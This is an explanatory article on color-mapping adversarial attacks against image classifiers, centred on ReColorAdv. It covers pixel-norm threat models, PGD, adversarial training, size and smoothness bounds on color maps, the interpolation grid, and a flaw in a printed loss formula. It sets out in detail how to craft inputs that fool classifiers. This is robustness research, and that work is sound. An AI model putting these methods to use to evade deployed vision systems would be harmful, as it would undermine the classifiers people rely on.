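# Smooth color-mapping attacks on image classifiers

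## Adversarial examples and the limits of pixel norms

A color-mapping attack fools an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, by changing the colors in a picture. The attacker picks one function from colors to colors and applies it to every pixel, so all pixels of the same red, for example, become the same slightly lighter red. The function must change each color only a little and change similar colors in similar ways. If the attack works, a person sees an ordinary photograph, perhaps under slightly different light, but the classifier gives it the wrong label. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, ReColorAdv.

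In most research on fooling classifiers, the attacker changes each pixel independently and keeps every change tiny. Color-mapping attacks allow larger changes but use nearly all of the methods developed for small ones, so this section starts with the older approach.

### How a classifier goes wrong

A digital color picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. Image files usually store each as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers typically divide these values by 255, so 0 means off and 1 means full strength.

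A classifier takes in this list and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the logits as the inputs to the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. If the logits are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit, so an attacker only needs to raise one wrong logit above the right one.

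Most measurements of color-mapping attacks use two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values per image. ImageNet-100 has larger photographs from every tenth class of the 1,000-class ImageNet, with the classes ordered by their identifiers in WordNet, a lexical database of English.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network they studied, they found changes that a person could hardly see. The search matters because random changes of the same size have very little effect. In one comparison on handwritten digits, random noise with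 a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where the whole pixel range is 1, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimized changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simple explanation for this. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker can increase the sum by $\epsilon m n$ by shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. For a CIFAR-10 picture and an $\epsilon$ of 0.03, the increase is about $92m$, although no input has moved by more than 3% of its range. Random shifts would mostly cancel out. The explanation is exact only for linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough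 to linear for it to apply.

### Threat models and pixel norms

A claim that a classifier resists attack requires a threat model, which is the set of changed images that an attacker may produce from a given image. Without one, the claim is meaningless, because an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and even a perfect classifier would change its label.

By far the most common choice is the additive threat model, in which each pixel value gets its own independent shift and a norm limits the shifts taken together:

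$$(x_1, \dots, x_n) \to (x_1 + \delta_1, \dots, x_n + \delta_n), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

Two norms are used most often. The L-infinity norm is the largest shift in any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The usual bound is 8/255, about 0.031 or 3% of the pixel range, so an attacker can move a stored value of 200 to anywhere from 192 to 208, and can shift every other value by as much at the same time. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so a larger shift in one value leaves less room for shifts in the others. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses an L2 bound of 1 on CIFAR-10, which allows an attacker to shift all 3,072 values by about 0.018 each, or a single value from 0 to its maximum.

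Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L-infinity bound by the precision of image files. An 8-bit file cannot record differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to them. This argument does not justify the commonly used bound of 8/255, which is eight times as large. That bound rests on the looser assumption that people overlook changes of that size.

### Projected gradient descent

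The standard way to search an additive threat model is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. A common one is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. The attack then has three steps:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the bound around it.
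2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and move each value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the threat model. For an L-infinity bound, this just means resetting any value that has strayed too far to the nearest allowed one.

The attacker repeats the second and third steps a set number of times. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the network's weights, $y$ for the right label, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection,

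$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

A single step of full size $\epsilon$ gives the older and weaker fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

Ordinary classifiers have no resistance to this kind of attack. Laidlaw and Feizi attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network that classified 92.2% of clean test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under a given attack, was 0.0% under an L-infinity attack with a bound of 8/255.

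Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can fail when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any predicted label. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings (two improved versions of PGD, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and the gradient-free Square Attack) and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. They tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, by more than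 10% for 13 of the models. AutoAttack is still widely used, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it and calls it a popular benchmark.

A classifier may face several kinds of attack, and separate accuracy scores for each can overstate how well it withstands all of them. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore report union accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every attack in a set, with each attack run separately. If 60% of images survive one attack and 50% survive another, union accuracy can be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how much the two groups of images overlap.

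### Adversarial training

The most successful defence trains the network on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change in the allowed set $S$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the attacked image. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images against the current network, updates the weights using the resulting images, and repeats. $S$ does not have to be a set of small, independent pixel changes. Any threat model can be used if there is an attack good enough to search it.

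To make a network more robust, the perturbations used in training have to come from a real attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and measured their error under the fast gradient sign method. The error was 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on attacked digits. Training with random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect, leaving the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

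On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against PGD with a bound of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2. It reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a stronger attack of 20 steps. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight points. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) presents TRADES, a variant that lets the developer choose how to weight accuracy against robustness. Its loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another that penalizes any difference between the network's predictions on a clean image and on its attacked version.

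### What a pixel norm leaves out

These methods protect against changes inside the chosen threat model, but their developers didn't claim that the threat model contains the right changes. Carlini and Wagner wrote that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity", and Mądry and colleagues left broader notions of similarity to future work.

The easiest counterexample is a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel. It looks the same, but its pixel values change a lot wherever there is an edge or a texture, so the L2 distance is large. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2018) introduces an attack, stAdv, based on this observation. StAdv moves pixels rather than changing their values, following a smooth flow field in which neighboring pixels have small, nearly identical displacements.

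Xiao and colleagues noted that L2 distance is also sensitive to changes in lighting. Darkening a whole picture by 10% multiplies every pixel value by 0.9. A value of 0.8 drops to 0.72, and this shift of 0.08 is over two and a half times the 8/255 bound. Any value above about 0.31 shifts by more than the bound, and a picture with any pure white in it can darken by only about 3% before it leaves the threat model. For a CIFAR-10 picture with all its values near 0.5, darkening by 10% gives an L2 distance of about 2.8, against a bound of 1. Yet Laidlaw and Feizi say that one can darken or lighten an entire image "by quite a bit" before anyone notices. They offer this as an observation, not a measurement, but it fits the everyday experience of dimming a screen.

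In a patch of pale sky where every value is 0.8, darkening every value to 0.72 leaves the patch smooth. If an attacker instead lowers each value to 0.72 or raises it to 0.88 at random, with equal probability, neighboring values differ by up to 0.16, about 41 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the sky is visibly speckled. The two changes have exactly the same L-infinity and L2 norms, because both norms depend only on the sizes of the shifts, not on whether neighboring values shift in the same direction.

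No choice of $\epsilon$ solves this problem. A bound small enough to exclude the speckle also excludes the darkening, so a classifier that resists every change within the bound may still fail on a slightly dimmer photograph. Raising the bound enough to allow the darkening also allows the speckle, and training then has to include pictures that no longer look natural. With a large enough bound, the task becomes impossible. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform gray.

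Laidlaw and colleagues found the same problem when they compared adversarial examples from five kinds of attack on ImageNet-100, including StAdv and ReColorAdv. The L2 and L-infinity distances between the examples and their originals differed vastly from one kind of attack to another, even where the changes were about equally visible. They concluded that adversarial training with a pixel norm would need a huge bound to cover all five attacks, and would perform poorly as a result.

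The darkened sky differs from the speckled one because a single rule, "multiply by 0.9", produced all of its shifts. This rule keeps equal values equal, and an edge between a bright region and one half as bright keeps its two-to-one ratio. An attacker who must use one rule throughout cannot add speckle to a uniform sky, because the rule changes every pixel with value 0.8 to the same new value. Laidlaw and Feizi propose bounding the rule and letting each pixel's change follow from it, which they call a functional threat model. The attacker can no longer change pixels separately but is allowed larger shifts. When ReColorAdv works on red, green and blue values, its bound is 0.1, or about 25/255, roughly three times the usual allowance.

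## One function for every pixel, bounded in size and smoothness

A single function gives pixels of the same color the same new color, so it cannot speckle a uniform sky. But skies in photographs usually contain slightly different blues, and an erratic function could shift two similar blues in opposite directions. A functional threat model therefore also has to limit which functions the attacker may use.

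### The functional threat model

Laidlaw and Feizi set their threat model beside the additive one:

$$\text{additive:}\quad (x_1, \dots, x_n) \to (x_1 + \delta_1, \dots, x_n + \delta_n)$$
$$\text{functional:}\quad (x_1, \dots, x_n) \to (f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

In the second line, each $x_i$ is a whole pixel, a point with three coordinates in a color space, and the color map $f$ sends colors to colors. Because $f$ depends on all three coordinates together, it can lighten dark reds and leave bright reds alone. It does not depend on a pixel's position or surroundings.

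The attacker picks a new color map for each picture, not one for the whole dataset. The map must come from a family $\mathcal{F}$ of allowed functions, and the threat model for a picture is the set of images those functions can produce from it. If $\mathcal{F}$ contained every function, the attacker could turn all pixels black. The scheme also works for data other than pictures. Laidlaw and Feizi mention raising the volume of every timestep in an audio clip and replacing a word with its synonym throughout a document.

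Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people can overlook even large changes of this kind because the changes preserve relations between pixels, such as shape boundaries and shading. *ALA* (2022), which presents an attack on the lightness of pictures, similarly attributes the natural look of its results to a filter that adjusts lightness by intensity level, which avoids messy changes to individual pixels. However, using one function is not enough to preserve boundaries, because if $f$ sends two different colors to the same color, any boundary between them disappears. How much of a picture survives depends on $\mathcal{F}$, which Laidlaw and Feizi restrict with two bounds.

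### The size bound

The size bound limits how far the color map may move any color:

$$|f(x) - x| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every color } x.$$

The difference $s(x) = f(x) - x$ is the shift that the map gives to color $x$, and the size bound limits every shift to at most $\epsilon$. ReColorAdv applies this bound to each color coordinate separately, with limits $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$.

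When the coordinates are red, green and blue, this is closely related to a pixel norm. If no color moves by more than 0.1 in any channel, then no pixel value in the picture changes by more than 0.1. Every example that an RGB color map produces therefore lies inside an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around the original picture. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, write ReColorAdv's size bound in just this way, as $\|x - f(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. They object that a bound on pixels has nothing in particular to do with color transformations. (In CIELUV the bound applies to lightness and chroma, so the largest possible change in red, green or blue varies from color to color.)

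A classifier that withstood every L-infinity change of up to 0.1 would also withstand every RGB color map within the size bound. This is little practical help to a defender, because the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 is three times as wide as the usual one and contains a lot of visible speckle.

The size bound on its own adds very little to this ball. Suppose that all pixels of a picture have different colors, and take any additive change in which every $|\delta_i|$ is at most $\epsilon$ and every result is a valid color. Define a color map by

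$$f(x_i) = x_i + \delta_i \ \text{ for each pixel } x_i, \qquad f(x) = x \ \text{ for every other color.}$$

If no two pixels in a picture share a color, a single function can map each pixel's original color to its changed color without conflict. This function reproduces the additive change exactly, and it satisfies the size bound if no color channel changes by more than $\epsilon$. For such a picture, the functional threat model with only a size bound is therefore the same set as the L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$, and requiring one function for every pixel adds no restriction.

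Photographs can come close to this case. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, and an 8-bit file can represent 16.8 million colors. The argument is weaker for gray-scale pictures, which have only 256 levels, so some of the 1,024 pixels must share a level and change together. But a color map within the size bound can still push adjacent gray levels far apart. If a sky alternates between the stored values 204 and 205, the map can lower the first by a tenth of the full range and raise the second by the same amount. The almost uniform sky then has jumps of about 52 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Laidlaw and Feizi note that the size bound still admits functions that map similar colors very differently.

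### The smoothness bound

Their second bound compares the shifts of similar colors:

$$\|x - y\| \le r \;\Rightarrow\; \|s(x) - s(y)\| \le \epsilon_{\text{smooth}} \quad \text{for all colors } x, y.$$

The shifts applied to any two colors within a distance $r$ of each other differ by at most $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$. If the map lightens green, it has to lighten yellow-green by nearly as much. The bound applies to every color in the color space, even those not in the image.

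A gray-scale example shows how much this changes. Grays run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the size bound is 0.1, $r$ is 0.1, and $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$ is 0.02. The values of $r$ and $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$ are illustrative. Laidlaw and Feizi give none because ReColorAdv compares neighboring points on a grid of colors and penalizes uneven shifts instead of forbidding them.

Under the size bound alone, the attacker can raise a gray of 0.3 by 0.1 and lower a gray of 0.5 by 0.1, so their shifts can differ by 0.2. The smoothness bound applies only to grays at most 0.1 apart, but it limits this pair indirectly. The shifts of 0.3 and 0.4 can differ by at most 0.02, and so can those of 0.4 and 0.5. The shifts of 0.3 and 0.5 can therefore differ by at most 0.04, even if no pixel in the picture has the value 0.4.

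The same chain works for any two colors in three dimensions, with the steps running along the straight line between them. If the colors are a distance $d$ apart, $\lceil d/r \rceil$ steps of length at most $r$ connect them, where $\lceil \cdot \rceil$ means rounding up. Their shifts can then differ by at most $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}} \lceil d/r \rceil$ or twice the size bound, whichever is smaller.

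### Which contrasts must survive

The contrast between two grays $x < y$ is $y - x$ before the attack and $(y - x) + s(y) - s(x)$ after it. To erase the contrast, the attacker must give the darker gray a larger shift than the lighter one, and the chain argument limits how much larger. The table gives the smallest contrast the attacker can leave between several pairs of grays. A negative number means the originally darker gray can end up lighter than the other.

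| Pair of grays | Contrast before | Smallest contrast, size bound only | Smallest contrast, both bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.41 | 0.01 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0.40 and 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 and 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the size bound alone, only contrasts larger than 0.2 are sure to survive, so an attacker could erase most of the shading on a face. With both bounds, any two grays more than 0.02 apart stay distinct and in the same order. The smoothness bound matters most for moderate contrasts, such as those between an object and a background of similar brightness. It adds nothing for black and white, because ten steps of 0.02 already add up to the 0.2 that the size bound allows.

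These guarantees depend on $\epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$ being well below $r$. If the two were equal, each step of the chain could lose all the contrast it covered, and only the size bound would limit the loss. The guarantees also require a hard limit, but ReColorAdv uses a penalty, so it can exceed the limit for some colors when doing so helps enough to fool the classifier.

The smoothness bound gives no protection below a contrast of 0.02. It doesn't require the color map to be continuous, so shifts can jump up and down between neighboring grays as long as they stay within a band 0.02 wide. In the sky that alternates between 204 and 205, the attacker can still increase the difference from one step to about six. More generally, if all grays in a picture differ, a color map can reproduce any additive change of up to 0.01 per pixel, about 2.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, since two such changes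 never differ by more than 0.02. For that picture, the functional threat model contains the whole L-infinity ball of radius 0.01 and lies inside the ball of radius 0.1. It also allows some changes larger than 0.01, but similar grays must then shift by similar amounts.

### Why not a Lipschitz bound?

Mathematicians usually express smoothness with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far apart a function can send two inputs relative to their original distance:

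$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le \kappa \|x - y\|.$$

Laidlaw and Feizi considered this condition and rejected it because it admits constant functions. A function that maps every color to the same gray satisfies the bound for any $\kappa$, even zero, but erases the picture.

Laidlaw and Feizi's objection to a Lipschitz bound, as they state it, applies only when the bound is used without a size bound. A constant function sends black and white to the same color, so it moves at least one of them by 0.5 or more. Any size bound below 0.5 therefore excludes constant functions, and ReColorAdv's bound in RGB is 0.1.

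A weaker version of the objection survives, because a function can be constant over part of its range. Consider

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + 0.1 & \text{if } x < 0.4 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.4 \le x \le 0.6 \\ x - 0.1 & \text{if } x > 0.6. \end{cases}$$

The function moves no gray by more than 0.1 and no two grays farther apart, so it satisfies the size bound and a Lipschitz bound with $\kappa = 1$. But it turns a foggy photograph whose grays all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 into a blank gray rectangle. A smaller $\kappa$ doesn't help, because it would also exclude the function that changes nothing, whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The smoothness bound in the gray-scale example does exclude the function that erases the foggy photograph, because it shifts 0.4 by 0.1 and 0.5 by nothing, a difference five times the limit.

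The trouble is that a Lipschitz bound on $f$ is one-sided. It stops colors from moving too far apart but lets them merge. Applying the bound to the shift $s$ instead fixes this. A proof in *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018), which concerns neural network layers that add a correction to their input, covers this case exactly. If $s$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ below 1, the triangle inequality gives

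$$(1 - L)\,\|x - y\| \;\le\; \|f(x) - f(y)\| \;\le\; (1 + L)\,\|x - y\|.$$

The left-hand side keeps the picture intact. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) calls functions with bounds on both sides bi-Lipschitz and notes that a positive lower bound ensures different inputs give different outputs.

With $L = 0.2$, every contrast in a gray-scale picture changes by at most 20%. Grays that are 0.1 apart get shifts that differ by at most 0.02, so the map also satisfies the smoothness bound from the example. The converse is false, because the smoothness bound permits small jumps. Laidlaw and Feizi were right to prefer a condition on the shift, but their stated reason doesn't rule out a Lipschitz condition on the shift, which would protect small contrasts as well as large ones.

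### Earlier color attacks as special cases

Three older attacks also apply one function to every pixel, and Laidlaw and Feizi list them as special cases of the functional threat model. Each uses a much smaller family of functions than ReColorAdv, and the families differ in whether they satisfy the bound on size, the bound on smoothness, or both.

The oldest uses a single fixed function. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, tested classifiers on photographic negatives, in which every channel value $x$ becomes

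$$f(x) = 1 - x.$$

Making a negative of an image requires no optimization. A network that recognized 98.5% of German traffic signs in color recognized only 12.7% of their negatives. Ten people's accuracy on the same task fell only from 98.5% to 97.3%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the best of five networks fell from 84.0% to 47.9%. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to the variety of colors within each class.

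Inversion shifts a value $x$ by $1 - 2x$, so black and white move across the whole range and middle gray doesn't move. Grays 0.1 apart get shifts that differ by 0.2, ten times the limit in the gray-scale example. Inversion breaks both bounds, but it satisfies a Lipschitz bound with $\kappa = 1$ because it reverses every contrast without changing its size.

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, made the function adjustable. They worked in HSV, a color space whose coordinates are hue (the position on the color wheel, from 0 to 1), saturation (colorfulness) and value (the largest of red, green and blue). Their attack shifts the hue of all pixels by one amount and the saturation by another:

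$$f(h, s, v) = (h + \delta_h,\; s + \delta_s,\; v),$$

with hue wrapping around at 1 and saturation clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The search tries up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts. It draws the hue shift from the whole color wheel and the saturation shift from an interval that starts at zero and widens with each trial. This reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against small pixel changes did hardly better, at 8.4%. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing how people perceive adversarial examples, describes this as the first color-based "unrestricted" attack, a term for attacks that do without the usual norm bounds.

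The attack gives every color the same shift in HSV coordinates, apart from the clipping, so it satisfies even the strictest smoothness bound. But a hue shift of one third turns pure red into pure green, so a smoothness bound alone is as inadequate as a size bound alone.

The attack also shows that smoothness depends on the color space. A person would struggle to tell apart two near-grays with RGB values (0.50, 0.49, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50, 0.49), but the first has a red hue and the second a green one. Raising the saturation of both by 0.5 shifts them identically in HSV but very differently in RGB, to a dull red (0.50, 0.24, 0.24) and a dull green (0.24, 0.50, 0.24).

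The third special case is an affine function of each channel,

$$f(x) = \alpha x + \beta,$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1 and $\beta$ close to 0, which slightly changes a picture's contrast and brightness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, a different group from the developers of TRADES, used it on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. The affine change does not fool the classifier by itself, and accuracy on the changed pictures barely drops. But when an ordinary additive attack follows, it succeeds with small changes even against adversarially trained classifiers. Their explanation is that the affine change moves a picture away from the training data, and adversarial training gives good protection only near that data.

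Darkening a whole picture by 10% applies an affine function with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0$. Its largest shift is 0.1, and grays 0.1 apart get shifts that differ by 0.01, so it meets both bounds in the gray-scale example. Laidlaw and Feizi complain that the three older attacks often produce unrealistic or noticeable results, such as green skies, purple grass and inverted street signs. Hue shifts and inversion could produce these results, but an affine function with $\alpha$ near 1 would not.

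### Related attacks at the edge of the definition

The filter in *Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) passes each channel through a rising piecewise-linear curve, so a pixel's new red value depends only on its old red value. In a general color map, it can also depend on the old green and blue values. This makes the attack modestly stronger in RGB. When Laidlaw and Feizi restricted ReColorAdv to a separate function for each channel, an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 9.3% accuracy, compared with 8.2% under the unrestricted version.

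In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the single function but dropped the size bound on colors. Their attack applies one affine map to all pixels, with a 3-by-3 matrix that mixes the three color coordinates. It chooses the map so that the result has colors typical of real photographs of similar scenes. They criticize ReColorAdv for allowing only relatively small changes. When examples made against a ResNet-18 were tested on a VGG-19, their attack fooled the second network 72.1% of the time and ReColorAdv 39.9%. ReColorAdv's bounds may explain part of this gap, but the two attacks also search in different ways.

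Some color attacks fall outside the functional threat model. ColorFool treats skies, plants, water and people differently from the rest of a picture, so the same green can change in one place but not in another. The cAdv attack converts the picture to gray and recolors it with a neural network, which makes a pixel's new color depend on its surroundings.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues use the term "functional threat model" more loosely in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026). Their attack alters photographs of faces to disrupt face-swapping software, partly by relighting the face from a different direction. Two patches of skin that start the same color can then end up different colors if they face different ways, which no function of color alone could achieve. In their view, the 2019 threat model makes changes harder to notice but restricts the attacker too much,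 so they add an L-infinity change of up to 0.02 to the relighting.

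## How ReColorAdv finds a color map

ReColorAdv uses projected gradient descent to search for a color map that fools a given classifier while staying within the size and smoothness bounds. Projected gradient descent can adjust only a finite list of numbers, but a function on a whole color space has infinitely many values, so ReColorAdv stores the map's output at a finite grid of colors and computes every other output from the stored ones. The search then adjusts the stored numbers much as an L-infinity attack adjusts pixel values.

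Laidlaw and Feizi built the attack with *mister_ed*, a library for writing attacks and defences in PyTorch, a common programming framework for neural networks. For each picture, the attack goes through these steps:

1. Convert every pixel from RGB to the chosen color space, and rescale the three coordinates so that they run from 0 to 1. (If the attack works in RGB, there is nothing to do here.)
2. Place a regular grid of points in the color space, and store an output color for each grid point.
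3. Compute a new color for every pixel by interpolating between the stored colors around it.
4. Convert the new picture back to RGB, run the classifier on it, and compute the loss.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored number, and take a step that lowers the loss.
6. Clip each stored color so that no coordinate is farther from the grid point's own color than the size bound allows.
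7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 a set number of times, then return the picture from the iteration with the lowest loss.

ReColorAdv lowers a loss that is meant to be small when the classifier is wrong. The L-infinity version of projected gradient descent raises a loss instead, but this is only a difference in sign.

### From a grid to a function

The RGB grid has 25 points along each coordinate. Neighboring points are 1/24 apart, or about 11 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so most pixel colors fall between grid points. Each of these colors lies in a small cube whose eight corners are grid points, and trilinear interpolation maps it to a weighted average of the output colors stored at those corners. *10.6 Noise*, a section of an online textbook on rendering, notes that the same method works in any number of dimensions $d$, with $2^d$ surrounding points.

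The arithmetic is easier to follow on a coarser grid with a spacing of 0.1. Suppose a pixel has the RGB color (0.32, 0.55, 0.76). Its red value is 20% of the way from 0.3 to 0.4, so corners with a red value of 0.3 get a factor of 0.8 and corners with 0.4 get 0.2. Green is halfway between 0.5 and 0.6, so both sides get 0.5. Blue is 60% of the way from 0.7 to 0.8, so corners with 0.7 get 0.4 and corners with 0.8 get 0.6. A corner's weight is the product of its three factors. The table shows the calculation of the pixel's new red value from invented stored values.

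| Corner (red, green, blue) | Weight | Stored red value | Weight × stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.0560 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.0592 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.0816 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.0864 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.0172 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.0180 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.0252 |
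| (0.4, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.0264 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.3700 |

The pixel's red value rises from 0.32 to 0.37. Applying the same weights to the stored green and blue values gives its new green and blue values. A second pixel with a red value of 0.33 and the same green and blue gets slightly different weights, and its red value rises to 0.378. The gap between the two pixels' red values therefore shrinks from 0.01 to 0.008.

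Interpolating the corners' own colors, instead of their stored outputs, just gives back the pixel's original color. It follows that the shift of any color is the weighted average of the shifts at the corners:

$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j(x)\, s(g_j),$$

where $g_j$ is a grid point and $w_j(x)$ is its weight for color $x$. If all the stored shifts are zero, the picture doesn't change at all. And since an average can't exceed the largest of its terms, clipping the shifts at the grid points is enough to keep every color in the space within the size bound.

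The interpolated map is also continuous, which the smoothness bound alone doesn't require. Under the RGB size bound of 0.1, the shifts at two neighboring grid points can differ by at most 0.2 in any channel, and the shift changes gradually between them. Two colors that differ by one step in a single channel are less than a tenth of a grid spacing apart, so their shifts can differ by at most about five steps. With only a size bound, their shifts could differ by 51 steps.

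The gradient runs through the same weights in the other direction. If $L$ is the loss, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(g_j)} = \sum_i w_j(x_i)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x_i)}.$$

Each pixel contributes to the update of the eight stored colors around it, in proportion to the weight. If making half of the pixels in a patch of sky bluer and the other half less blue would fool the classifier, their contributions mostly cancel. An additive attack could make both changes.

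### More adjustable numbers than pixel values

One might expect ReColorAdv to be a restricted attack because it has few numbers to adjust. In fact, a 25-by-25-by-25 grid has 15,625 points, each storing three coordinates, for a total of 46,875 numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 pixel values, so the color map has about 15 times as many adjustable numbers as an L-infinity attack on the same picture. (The CIELUV grid has slightly more, 49,152.)

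Many of these numbers have no effect on a particular picture. The 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture have at most 8,192 corners between them. If no two pixels shared a corner, 24,576 numbers would affect the picture, eight for each pixel value, and the attacker could move every pixel independently up to the size bound.

The restriction arises because pixels with similar colors share corners. Suppose 300 sky pixels have colors within one cube of the grid. An additive attack can set their 900 values separately, but ReColorAdv controls all of them through the 24 numbers at the cube's corners. A picture of colorful confetti therefore gives the attacker much more freedom than one of an airplane in a clear sky, although the grid and the size bound are the same. The grid also doesn't grow with the picture. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 values, more than three times as many as the grid.

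A coarser grid has larger cubes, so more pixels share corners and the map can vary less from color to color. Laidlaw and Feizi deliberately use the grid's resolution as a second way to keep the map smooth.

### The misclassification loss

The loss has two parts, one for fooling the classifier and one for smoothness. For the first part, Laidlaw and Feizi say that they use a loss from Carlini and Wagner, and print it as

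$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne y}\,(z_i - z_y),\; 0\Big),$$

where $z_i$ are the classifier's logits for the changed picture and $y$ is the right class. They then minimize it. This can't be what they meant. If the right class has a logit of 5 and the best wrong class has 3, the printed loss is $\max(3 - 5, 0) = 0$, which is already the minimum. If the attack succeeds and the logits become 3 and 4, the loss goes up to 1. Minimized literally, the formula rewards correct classification.

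The slip probably comes from the difference between two kinds of attack. Carlini and Wagner wrote their loss for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label $t$. With $t$ in place of $y$, the formula is right, because the loss falls to zero once the target has the largest logit. An untargeted attacker, who will accept any wrong label, has to reverse the difference:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\Big(z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i,\; 0\Big).$$

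This gives a loss of 2 for the first pair of logits and 0 for the second. The version of the Carlini-Wagner attack in adversarial-attacks-pytorch, a separate library of standard attacks, treats the two cases this way. Its code subtracts the target's logit from the largest other logit in targeted mode, and the largest other logit from the correct class's logit in untargeted mode.

Maximizing the printed formula wouldn't fix it, because the printed loss is zero for any picture the classifier gets right by a clear margin. It stays zero under small changes, so its gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow.

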